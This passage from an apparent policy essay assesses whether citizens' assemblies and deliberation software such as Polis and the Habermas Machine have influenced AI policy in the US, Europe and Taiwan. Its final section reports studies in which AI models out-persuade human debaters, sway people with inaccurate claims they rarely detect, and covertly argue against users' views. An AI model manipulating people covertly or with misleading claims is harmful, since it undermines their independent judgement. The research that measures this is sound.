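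On the second weekend, members acted out situations involving AI. In one, a 911 caller dealing with a heart attack could not get an automated phone system to recognize how serious it was. Snohomish County's 911 calls go to human operators, so the scene showed the failure of a system the county did not have. Such scenes can make people more cautious than the evidence warrants. A second scene in which AI helped an operator would have been a simple way to balance it.

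Members then wrote proposals and stuck them on the classroom walls for others to comment on. One group wanted the county to stop using any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, and others preferred a limit of 5%. When facilitators combine or tidy up proposals at this stage, they can change the meaning. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* says that members should have the final say over the wording. In Snohomish, members edited the text on monitors at their tables before voting.

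### The vote and the council's response

On the final weekend, members voted anonymously on their phones. A proposal needed 80% support to become a recommendation. *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) reports that 35 of more than 50 proposals passed. Those with between 50% and 80% also went into the assembly's report, listed as having "broad support". Members could watch the count on a large screen as votes came in, so some may have followed the majority. Hiding the count until everyone had voted would have prevented that.

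Only one recommendation was unanimous: the county should use AI only where, after weighing things like accuracy and accountability, it is the best solution to a problem. Other successful proposals would require the county to:

- leave final decisions to humans
- tell residents immediately when they are dealing with an AI system, and disclose when staff use AI to answer their emails
- have an employee check any algorithm's result that harms a resident, and offer an appeal
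- audit AI systems, with the frequency depending on how risky they are
- give residents legal recourse if their data leaks
- create a "human oversight board" of independent technical experts, residents and county employees.

A high threshold prevents a bare majority from passing a proposal, but it gives a small minority a veto. With 29 people voting, an 80% threshold requires 24 votes, so any six people could block a proposal. The assembly rejected a proposal that the county should use AI to help employees and not to replace an entire department or type of job. It failed by one vote, with 23 of 29 (79%) in favor.

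The threshold also favors proposals that few people would oppose. More than 95% of members agreed that the county should consider AI's effects on its budget, which it would presumably do anyway. If the council adopts only such recommendations, uptake could look high even though the assembly changed very little. Adopting the oversight board and the right to legal recourse would be better evidence of influence, because they would cost the county money or limit what it can do.

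All the recommendations are advisory. DemocracyNext says the authority that convenes an assembly should commit publicly to responding, and then report regularly on what it has carried out. The Herald's editorial said in January that the council would be expected to say which proposals it planned to implement and explain its choices. Mead told Sanford that the council probably could not adopt all the proposals, but that filing them away would be "a disappointment".

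Members were due to present their report on July 8. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported the council's recognition of their work a few days later. There is no sign that the council has since adopted any of the 35 recommendations, given reasons for rejecting them, or changed a decision because of them. New America's page for a November 2 event, with Mead and Nehring among the speakers, describes what the assembly approved but mentions no resulting county policy. The council can act quickly, as it did in June when it passed an emergency moratorium on data center development.

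### Do assemblies leave out power?

Even a well-run assembly may be the wrong model for democratic politics. People usually get what they want from government by organizing, through parties, unions, churches and patients' groups. These groups last for years, bargain with each other repeatedly, and can make trouble for officials who ignore them. An assembly's members are strangers who meet for a few weekends to reason about the common good and then disband. Critics who see politics as a contest between organized interests think this is why assemblies so often fail to change policy.

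The redesign of the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the US shows what organized groups can do. The algorithm affects who lives and who dies. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate, and patients and donor families, who had different ideas of fairness, had to fight to be included. The debate took a decade and fully satisfied no one, but it produced a compromise that most participants could accept. They had a reason to compromise because they had to keep dealing with one another.

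In Snohomish, the proposal to limit the replacement of workers failed by one vote, and county staff had not been allowed to address the assembly. A union could have bargained over the proposal and kept bargaining after the vote. The assembly's members exchanged phone numbers and left. A few returned to present the report, but they had no organization to pressure the council. Similarly, officials in Model Cities seldom shared power until angry residents demanded it.

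James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed deliberative polling, describes a panel as a stand-in for the whole population meeting in conditions "where it can really consider competing arguments" (quoted by Flanigan and colleagues). Organized groups can't stand in for the whole population, because they speak for their own members and many people don't belong to one. Mackey Guenther, a facilitator in Snohomish who used to collect public comments for a nearby city, told KNKX that older, retired homeowners were often overrepresented in ordinary consultations, while younger working families were absent.

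The two positions are compatible. An assembly is a better way to find out what an informed public would want, while organized groups are better at making officials act on it. Without outside allies, an assembly depends on the goodwill of the officials who receive its report.

### Why should everyone else accept the result?

Giving assemblies binding power would stop officials from ignoring them, but the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that it would also require everyone else to defer blindly to the members. People outside the assembly did not hear the evidence or choose the members, and they cannot vote them out.

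People outside the assembly can't assume that its members think as they do. The lottery makes the members resemble the public at the start, but the assembly then informs them, and their views may change as a result. An outsider who still disagrees has no particular reason to believe that three weekends of briefings would have changed their mind too. Lafont would rather use assemblies to start a wider public debate than to replace it.

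Fishkin's approach offers a partial answer. If a random sample changes its mind after hearing good arguments from several sides, the rest of the public probably would too under the same conditions. But outsiders learn from this only what they would probably conclude, not why, and people who must obey a rule are entitled to reasons. Publishing the evidence and the members' arguments would help those who have time to read them.

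The political theorist Hélène Landemore would give randomly selected bodies much more power than Lafont would. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she proposes a system in which other citizens can follow these bodies' work, put issues on the agenda and force a referendum on laws they oppose. Those citizens would still have to trust people they had not elected, but they would have ways to challenge them. Voters already defer to legislators on most questions without following the evidence, so some deference is unavoidable. Lafont would reply that voters can at least remove legislators.

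This objection hardly applies to Snohomish, where an elected council has the final say, but the council can also choose to do nothing. Ireland avoided both problems by holding referendums. Its assemblies recommended legalizing same-sex marriage and abortion, and voters approved the changes in 2015 and 2018. Nobody had to defer to the assemblies, and politicians could not claim that only a few dozen people wanted the change. The United States has no national referendum, so an American assembly on frontier AI would have to persuade Congress, a federal agency or the companies themselves.

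## What governments did with citizens' recommendations on AI

No citizens' assembly on AI has yet led to anything like Ireland's referendums. Between 2023 and 2025, five groups of residents in Europe and the United States studied AI and made recommendations. There is some evidence that officials used those of one group, an Irish citizens' jury (a smaller kind of assembly) on AI in healthcare. There is no sign that the other four changed a government's decision.

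| Group and organizer | Members and duration | Question | Main recommendations | Promised response | Traceable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK People's Panel on AI, 2023; Connected by Data, a campaign group | A small group from across England; one week | How to respond to the UK's AI Safety Summit and the events around it | A global governing body for AI | None known | Members spoke at an industry conference; no known policy change |
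| US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, 2023; a Syracuse University researcher and a nonprofit | 40 people; eight days online | The risks, benefits and responsibilities in four uses of AI | Developers and users of AI systems should answer for harm, with agencies and courts deciding who is at fault | None known | None known |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024; the foreign ministry | 60 people; three weekends | How AI should develop in Europe, and what Europe should focus on for five years | Stricter rules on deepfakes; human involvement in decisions; global agreements | To pass the work on to politicians | No known policy change |
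| Irish jury on AI in healthcare, 2024; IPPOSI, a group of patient organizations, scientists and industry | 24 people; 12 weeks, part-time | Whether Ireland should use more AI in healthcare | A regulator, a national strategy and human oversight | None known; jurors wrote to ministers asking them to engage | A 2026 strategy includes human oversight, but probably would have anyway |
| Assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, 2025; a university AI center | 40 people; four days | Members chose their own issues | A federal AI office; a levy on companies whose AI destroys jobs; a label for human work | None known | None known |

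### Where the groups agreed and disagreed

Citizens most often asked that people stay in charge of important decisions. The Belgian members wanted humans involved throughout a decision, not only at the end, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). The Irish jurors believed that AI in healthcare "should always work alongside humans", according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). The Swiss members' motto was "AI, good servant, bad master", and Snohomish County's assembly also wanted humans to make final decisions.

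The groups also wanted someone other than the companies to enforce the rules. Most of the American members wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to determine who is accountable when AI causes harm, according to the project's leader in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024). The Irish jury wanted a regulator and a separate commissioner to protect patients' rights. The Swiss members wanted an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance.

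These groups had different organizers, experts and questions, so one organizer's bias probably doesn't explain their agreement. But ordinary polls had already found much the same thing. The groups were more useful when they had to choose between goals, and they often disagreed about those choices.

The Swiss members proposed taxing AI providers that cause lasting job losses. The Belgians worried about holding back business and suggested taxing only the profits made from using AI. They also wanted Europe to invest more and decide faster to compete with other powers. The Swiss thought AI was perhaps already developing too fast for politics, and they didn't want an "all-AI" world. The Irish jury supported introducing low-risk tools early.

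The host may have influenced some proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the Swiss assembly, which the center ran with the University of Geneva. EPFL is a technical university, and one of its professors gave the introductory talk on AI. The members later recommended lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they evidently didn't feel pushed, but they could not easily judge which experts or arguments the hosts had left out.

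### Did anyone ask about frontier AI?

None of the groups was specifically asked to decide whether companies should train more capable models, or what tests those models should pass before release. The American members considered systems that use people's search histories, health records, faces and administrative data. The Irish jury considered only healthcare. The Swiss could have chosen frontier AI as an issue but concentrated on the state's role, education, work, copyright and responsible use.

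The UK's People's Panel on AI met at the time of the AI Safety Summit, where governments and companies discussed the risks of frontier AI. Its members followed the summit and attended events held alongside it. Their first recommendation was to create a global governing body for AI, according to Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*.

The Belgian panel's question mentioned the "further evolution and development" of AI. But Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the panel's sessions, argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that this wording took continued development for granted, so members could not really challenge it. The organizers also deliberately left out how the technology works, because they saw the members' expertise as "social and human, not technological". That might be reasonable for a discussion of deepfakes, but it would seriously handicap people deciding, say,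 how much compute a company may use before it needs a license.

The Belgian members wrote that a few mostly non-European companies, such as OpenAI, could decide the direction of AI development, and that such monopolies could endanger democracy. They admitted that they had not worked out a full position, and proposed a separate citizens' panel on the subject.

### Was the Belgian panel only for show?

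Petit and Oleart call the Belgian exercise "citizenwashing", a term similar to "participation washing". They report that its more than 40 experts came largely from research, consulting and business, and included no trade unions or critical digital rights groups. The organizers changed the mix of experts for the last session because they thought members had been too negative about AI in the early ones. A moderator interrupted a participant who asked why a discussion of AI in warfare had covered Ukraine but not Israel.

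This is good evidence that the organizers influenced the discussion. Petit and Oleart's claim that the results largely matched existing EU policy is less convincing. They write that the panel paid little attention to environmental effects, for example, but one of its nine main messages was about the environment. Members proposed that the EU assess every use of AI and financially penalize suppliers whose products fail.

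Members also disagreed with the EU's new AI Act. They were surprised that it treated deepfakes as low risk and wanted them classed as high risk. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU acknowledged "some distance" between citizens' concerns and the Act in its press release, *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*.

The bigger problem was that the disagreement came too late. EU negotiators had agreed on the Act on December 9, 2023, eleven weeks before the panel first met. The panel was better placed to influence the EU's strategic agenda for 2024–2029, which leaders adopted a month after members presented their report. But the organizers had guaranteed only that politicians would receive the panel's work.

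Officials still spoke warmly of the panel. The foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, wrote that the members' vision "will inspire the European Commission and the Belgian government". AGE Platform Europe, a network of older people's organizations, quotes Commission vice-president Dubravka Šuica, in connection with the final event, as saying "we should ensure we leave no one behind". The members had used almost the same words in their report, and repeating them did not commit the Commission to any action.

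The organizers had also asked the panel for a broad "vision" instead of recommendations, partly because technical advice would soon be out of date. This made the panel's influence very hard to measure, because it is much harder to check whether a government has carried out a vision than whether it has reclassified deepfakes.

### No effect, or no one measured it?

The Belgian panel had no effect on how the original AI Act classified deepfakes, because negotiators had already settled the text. In the British and American cases, there is no known effect on policy, but nobody seems to have looked for one systematically.

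Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023), published two weeks after the UK panel finished, reports one outside mention of it, in an environmental charity's account of an event. The organizers asked readers to tell them about any others. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) reports that by February 2024 the organizers had published a policy brief and two panel members had spoken at a conference run by the trade body TechUK. A research program, Public Voices in AI, later worked with the panel as an example of how to include the public. The panel therefore reached people interested in public participation, but it is unknown whether it changed any official's mind.

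In the United States, Zhang urged the Biden administration's agencies to consider using citizens' assemblies when writing AI rules, but did not mention any agency that had agreed to respond to this assembly. Brookings, a think tank, held an event about the project. Such publicity may influence officials, but finding out would require interviews or internal documents.

The Irish jury is the best documented. Its 24 members heard from experts in six online sessions, then met for a weekend to draft recommendations. They voted on a five-point scale: love it, like it, live with it, lament it or loathe it (Saintraint, 2025, *IPPOSI Citizens’ Jury on AI in Healthcare*). Approval required 80% support, as in Snohomish, but "live with it" counted as support. The jury approved 25 recommendations and published them in February 2025.

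Thirteen months later, the health minister launched *AI for Care*, Ireland's first national strategy for AI in healthcare. John Ward, a partner at the consultancy EY, wrote that it was "grounded in the IPPOSI Citizens’ Jury recommendations" (Ward (2026), in *Strategy meets reality*). Richard Greene, a senior official at the HSE, Ireland's public health service, had earlier said that keeping a "human in the loop" would be the overwhelming principle in its work on AI, and pointed out that the jury had recommended it (quoted in Lynch (2025), in *Progressing oversight of AI*). The principle is one of six in the final strategy (HSE (2026), in *Launch of AI For Care 2026-2030, first national AI strategy for healthcare*).

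But the government probably would have included that principle anyway. The EU AI Act already required human oversight of high-risk systems, and Greene told Lynch that clinicians regularly stressed the need to protect human decision-making. The jury's report didn't prompt the strategy itself either. According to a written answer in the Irish parliament in April 2025, the governing parties had committed to a strategy in their program for government, which they agreed that January, before the jury published its report. Greene had also sat on the jury's oversight panel, so the jury may have absorbed some of the officials' thinking as well as influencing it.

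The regulator, like the oversight board proposed in Snohomish, is a better test of citizens' influence. The jury wanted a single dedicated regulator, but Beauchamps, an Irish law firm, describes a system in which 15 authorities enforce AI rules, with two named for healthcare. The most likely explanation is that the jury gave officials another reason to do what they already favored, but had little influence where it asked for more.

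Comparing drafts of an AI strategy from before and after a citizens' jury reported could show whether the jury's recommendations changed it. Governments seldom publish such drafts, but they could at least answer each recommendation and say whether they had already planned to carry it out. Researchers could then count changes that were already planned separately from those that came after the consultation.

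### Why governments adopt some recommendations and not others

Ireland's assembly on abortion shows that citizens' recommendations can lead to constitutional change when conditions are good. Parliament set up the assembly in 2016 and required the government to respond to every recommendation. In April 2017, 87% of the members who voted opposed keeping the constitution's near-total ban on abortion unchanged, and 64% supported allowing abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee then studied the proposals, and in May 2018, 66.4% of voters voted to remove the ban.

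The assembly was only partly responsible for this, since campaigners had worked for decades to change the law. But it gave politicians evidence that ordinary people would support a bigger change than many politicians had expected, and the requirement to respond made its report harder to ignore.

Recommendations from a publicly sponsored assembly can still fail at a referendum. In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two constitutional amendments based on the work of a later assembly on gender equality, with 67.7% and 73.9% voting no. The government had weakened the assembly's wording on support for care before putting it to voters, so it is hard to tell whether they rejected the assembly's idea or the government's version of it.

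President Macron made an even stronger promise to France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, saying that its proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. In June 2020, the convention's 150 members made 149 proposals for cutting emissions. Macron immediately rejected three, including a 4% tax on large dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways.

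The government then weakened other proposals. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours. Members met again in February 2021 and rated how well the government had taken up their proposals, giving it an average of 3.3 out of 10. Estimates of the convention's success vary widely, largely because people disagree about whether to count weakened proposals.

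The French case suggests that cost can matter even when a president has made a public promise, and there is broader evidence for this from Spain. *Cherry-picking Participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed 571 proposals from participatory processes run by Spanish municipalities. Expensive proposals, and those that challenged existing policy, were less likely to succeed. Proposals with more support within the municipality did better, as did those from better-run processes. Participatory budgets, in which residents help decide how to spend public money, had particularly good results, possibly in part because a budget process settles where the money will come from.

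These studies and cases suggest that public bodies are most likely to act on a recommendation when they asked for it, must reply to it, receive it before deciding and can carry it out cheaply. The evidence is strongest for cost, because Font and colleagues compared hundreds of proposals. Evidence for the other conditions comes mainly from a few prominent cases.

For small exercises, good timing and a contact inside government may matter more than who formally organizes them. Belgium's AI panel had a public sponsor but no known effect on policy. Ireland's jury on AI in health had neither a public sponsor nor a guaranteed reply, yet of the AI groups it has the best claim to have influenced officials. Its report arrived just as they were beginning to write a strategy, and one of the people who might use it had helped oversee the jury.

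Cost is an obstacle to public control of frontier AI because governments have the strongest reasons to weaken the recommendations that would matter most. An assembly that recommended public education would be asking for something most governments already want. But delaying a new model until it passed independent tests could cost its developer billions of dollars, and a government might fear losing ground to a rival country.

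### Proposals for national assemblies

In 2025 and again in 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee called for a national citizens' assembly on AI. If parliament set one up on the same terms as the abortion assembly, the government would have to respond to every recommendation. This would be an improvement on the health jury, whose members had to write to ministers asking for their attention.

An Irish assembly on AI would be less likely to lead to a referendum, because Ireland holds referendums mainly to amend its constitution, and most AI policy doesn't require that. Ireland's 2023 assembly on drugs may be a closer model than the one on abortion. It made 36 recommendations about laws, policies and services (Health Research Board, *The Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use*, 2024), and changes of that sort depend on ministers and legislators. The EU sets the main rules for companies that sell frontier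 AI in Ireland. An Irish assembly could therefore have more influence over how public services use AI, how Irish authorities enforce EU rules and what Irish ministers argue for in Brussels than over how American companies train their models.

The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* (June 2026) announced a report recommending a citizens' assembly on AI to the Scottish and UK governments. The UK could give such an assembly a more direct role in frontier AI because a government institute already tests new models. Ministers could ask the assembly what should happen when a model fails those tests, and commit to replying to its recommendations before they decide.

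## Software that gathers and combines the views of large numbers of people

Most citizens' assemblies have room for only a few dozen people. A referendum can include everyone, but nobody has to hear the other side before voting. James Fishkin calls this problem a trilemma. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as a tension between including as many people as possible, treating them equally and having them consider the issue thoughtfully. Software might ease the tension by finding points of agreement among thousands of contributions. Two well-known tools are Polis, which counts votes on short statements, and the Habermas Machine, which writes statements for a group to consider.

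### How Polis ranks statements

Polis is an open-source website where an organizer asks a broad question, such as what rules AI companies should follow. Participants answer with short statements, which other participants see one at a time and mark "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Nobody can reply to anyone else, so there are no comment threads for a few loud people to dominate. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister until May 2024, stresses that participants write the statements themselves, whereas in a survey the pollster writes the questions.

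The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then uses principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to turn the table into a map on which people who vote alike are close together, and divides the people into groups. It doesn't need anyone's age, party or income. Finally, it looks for statements likely to win approval in every group, an approach that *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls bridging.

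To score a statement, Polis takes each group in turn, adds 1 to the number of members who agreed and 2 to the number who voted, and divides the first figure by the second. It then multiplies the groups' results together:

score = (agreements + 1)/(votes + 2) in group 1 × (agreements + 1)/(votes + 2) in group 2 × …

The extra 1 and 2 matter when few people have voted. If only one member of a group has voted on a statement, and that person agreed, the group's result is 2/3 instead of a misleading 100%.

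Suppose 100 people have voted on three statements, and the software has divided them into a group of 80 and a group of 20:

| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 4 | 76 | 73/82 × 5/22 = 0.20 |
| B | 52 | 13 | 65 | 53/82 × 14/22 = 0.41 |
| C | 4 | 20 | 24 | 5/82 × 21/22 = 0.06 |

Statement B scores twice as high as A, although 11 fewer people support it, because about two-thirds of each group agree with it. Statements score higher when their support is spread across groups, so a large group can't get its favorite statements to the top just by outnumbering the others. This is useful to a government that wants a policy most sides can accept.

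One drawback is that, in the example, an option backed by 76 people loses to one backed by 65. One more vote for B from the smaller group would raise B's score nearly four times as much as one more from the larger group. This extra weight gives organized interests a reason to vote as a bloc. If 20 people who worked for AI companies all voted the same way, the software might treat them as a separate group, and they could lower the score of any rule they disliked.

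The score can also fail the minorities it seems to protect. Suppose the smaller group consists mostly of illustrators, and statement C says AI companies should pay for the pictures they use in training. Everyone in the group agrees, but C ranks last because few people outside it do. Minorities fare even worse when their shared concern doesn't affect their other votes. Blind users of public services, for example, might be scattered across both groups, so the software wouldn't identify them as a group.

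The winner can depend on how the software groups people. If it had put all 100 people in one group, A would have scored 0.75 and B 0.65. Organizers should therefore publish the votes as well as the ranking, so that others can test whether a different grouping would change the result.

Another option is to choose a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to their support. *Habermolt* (2026) cites work on this by Fish and colleagues. In a set of five statements, the illustrators' group could expect about one to represent its view. A government would learn what each group wants, but would still have to find the compromise itself.

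Tools like Polis can also miss the reasoning behind people's votes, as Tessler and colleagues point out. One remedy is to use Polis to prepare for a discussion. vTaiwan, a Taiwanese participation project, used it on AI governance, and participants then discussed the five statements that had most divided people online. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that the discussion reduced polarization, though the effect varied by statement.

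### How the Habermas Machine writes a group's statement

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write a statement that people who disagree could all endorse. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In the experiments that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, small groups of UK residents, usually five people, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Everyone first spent five minutes writing an opinion in private. The process then went as follows:

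1. A language model read the opinions and wrote 16 possible group statements.
2. A second, smaller model predicted how each person would rank the 16, based on what that person had written.
3. The machine combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election. It used a voting rule called the Schulze method, which keeps very similar statements from splitting the vote.
4. The machine repeated this to produce several winners, which the participants rated and ranked for themselves.
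5. Participants wrote critiques of the group's favorite. The machine used them to write revised statements, and the group ranked those too.

The simulated election contributed more to the machine's success than the other parts that the researchers tested.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. Mediators received some training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Separate raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarized opinions or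 whether they included the minority's view. The machine therefore did somewhat better than paid amateurs, but a professional mediator might have done better than the machine.

The critiques helped. Groups preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. They also preferred revised statements to ones that the machine wrote without seeing the critiques.

People's views also moved closer together. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. However, groups also seemed to converge when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the method may matter more than the AI.

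Convergence could simply mean that the minority gave in to the majority. The researchers checked this by converting each text into numbers and estimating how much weight the machine gave to minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in line with their share, and 0.36 in the revised ones, which was more than their share. Participants' own views still shifted toward the majority overall.

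Only 200 of the 5,734 participants were recruited to be representative of the UK population. They met online for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine issues without hearing from experts. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The machine can't check facts, so if a group shares a mistaken belief, it may write a polished statement that repeats the mistake.

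Some critics reject the goal of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself never wanted people to steer deliberation toward consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. This is a good reply if the machine writes such statements, but its designers trained it to maximize endorsement, which could favor wording vague enough for everyone to accept. For example, a regulator could not enforce an agreement that companies should release models "responsibly."

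Participants also never speak to each other, which is why Ovadya and colleagues describe the process as a very controlled form of deliberation. This separation prevents anyone from dominating, but it leaves participants even less able than an assembly's members to organize afterward.

More recent work tries to involve more people. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of up to five, and suggested in 2024 that newer models could take in a thousand opinions at once. But even if a model can read that many opinions, a page of text may not represent them adequately. *Habermolt* points out that participants also still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This would save participants time, but they would lose the main advantage that deliberation has over polling, because they wouldn't hear the arguments that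 changed their representatives' positions.

### Taiwan's online assembly and the law on scam ads

Supporters of online deliberation often cite Taiwan, where scammers had been using fake celebrity endorsements in Facebook ads. In Tang's account, an online assembly in 2024 produced three ideas for dealing with such ads. More than 85% of participants were happy with the three ideas together, and the rest could accept them. The ideas became law, and deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94%.

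If this is right, it is a stronger case than any of the European and American assemblies on AI, but the account in the government's own report is more complicated.

To recruit people for a deliberative poll, the Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid responses. The poll took place on March 23, 2024, with 447 people in 44 small online groups. Stanford University's software managed speaking time and encouraged quiet participants to talk. Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024) reports that 436 people completed the surveys before and after the event.

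The topic was how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", which is much broader than scam ads. According to the ministry's report, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, 85.5% of participants wanted substantial fines for platforms that damaged information integrity by misusing AI, down 4.4 points after the discussion. Support for making platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyze content fell by 27.5 points, to 55.6%. The discussion evidently made people more cautious about some proposals. But 85% thought platforms should have primary responsibility for information integrity and 86% thought the government should, so many people must have agreed with both.

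None of the reported questions covered whether platforms should verify advertisers' identities or compensate scam victims, two measures that Tang describes as central parts of the law. Participants may have raised these ideas in their groups, since the ministry's summary mentions fraudulent information, but the report contains no vote on a package of three ideas.

The timing also makes it hard to credit the assembly with the law. The cabinet approved an anti-fraud package on May 9, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024), less than seven weeks after the assembly. The government had probably started work on such a large package before the assembly. The previous April, the Taipei Times (2023) had already quoted a call for a deadline for removing scam ads. The ministry wrote that the public's feedback "aligns with" the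 draft law, which is a weaker claim than Tang's.

The law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, passed in July 2024. It requires platforms to verify advertisers, disclose who paid for ads, and remove fraudulent ads within 24 hours of an official notice. In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million (about $33,000) for failing to disclose who was behind two ads (Focus Taiwan, *MODA fines Meta NT$1 million for ad disclosure violation under anti-fraud act*, 2025). It penalized the company again that August. By then Meta was removing, in time, 95% of the ads that Taipei's city government reported, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

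Scam ads became less common, but Tang's description of the problem as "all but solved" goes too far. AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Grapples with Intensifying Cybercrime* reports that the ministry had noticed a decline by December 2024. In May 2025, however, a critic quoted in the Taipei Times said that 90% of internet scam messages still came from Facebook. Scammers evidently kept trying, since Meta removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source* (2026).

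As with Ireland's jury on AI in healthcare, the assembly most likely gave officials public backing for something they already wanted to do. That may have helped the law pass.

### Who takes part, and who checks the summary

Online tools can include more people than an assembly, but a large sample isn't necessarily representative. In Taiwan, organizers recruited participants by text message, and fewer than 1% of the messages led to a valid response. The organizers matched participants to the population by age, gender and region, yet 88% had at least a college degree and 93% used a computer or the internet at work. A quota for education would have helped make the group more representative.

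Using AI to run a discussion about AI may also skew who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were skeptical of AI. A consultation on frontier AI that used an AI facilitator could therefore lose many of the people most likely to want strict rules, and so understate public concern.

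A model's own values could affect how it summarizes participants' views. The Economist compared 25 frontier AI models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. As Gardels recounts in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, the models often held more extreme values than the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey. Such a model might summarize a religious objection to AI companions as "some participants had cultural concerns", and an official reading the summary would not learn that the objection was religious.

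That comparison covers models' answers to questions about values, so it isn't direct evidence that their summaries are biased. The best test of summaries here is by Tessler and colleagues, and its results are fairly reassuring. On their measure, 96% of the Habermas Machine's statements fell within the range of the group's opinions. They also found no significant link between slanted statements and changes in participants' views. But the measure was crude. When they applied it to participants' own written opinions, it accounted for only 41% of the variation in the positions they reported. The measure would probably miss a change of emphasis like the one about companions.

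Organizers can make language model summaries easier to check. These summaries are harder to verify than a Polis score, which anyone with the votes can recalculate, because nobody can fully trace why a model chose one phrase over another. California faced this problem in Engaged California, its program for online public discussion, which took up AI policy in 2026. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026), an earlier round collected more than 2,500 ideas from over 1,450 state employees. For that round, the California Office of Data and Innovation had researchers draw up the categories before AI sorted the ideas, and kept a record of the instructions it gave the model. It also dropped a plan to rank the ideas because the data couldn't support a ranking.

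A record of the instructions lets an auditor run the same comments through another model and compare the results. Participants can do a simpler check by reading the summary and reporting anything that misrepresents them. The Habermas Machine's critique stage already lets participants do this.

Someone also has to choose how the software weighs people's views. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine could give everyone's preferences equal weight or consider only the person who most disliked a statement. Either choice is defensible, but the two could produce different results from the same opinions. If the organizer is a company or government with a stake in the outcome, it should announce its choice before it sees any opinions.

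### Could an AI facilitator change people's minds?

An AI system that discusses an issue with participants could also persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue for positions on British policy in text conversations. The models moved participants' views about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat on another topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, and 9.7 after practicing against the AI that had beaten them.

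Conversations with AI affected people's actions as well as their opinions. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could rarely tell when the AI had misled them.

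Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is less reassuring for a public consultation, because participants usually vote at the end of the discussion, when the effect is still strong.

Chatbots have much less influence in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states a custom chatbot. For some of them, it quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. Eight weeks of this changed support by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, though a broader three-question scale did show a small effect. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued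 openly changed support by 21 points.

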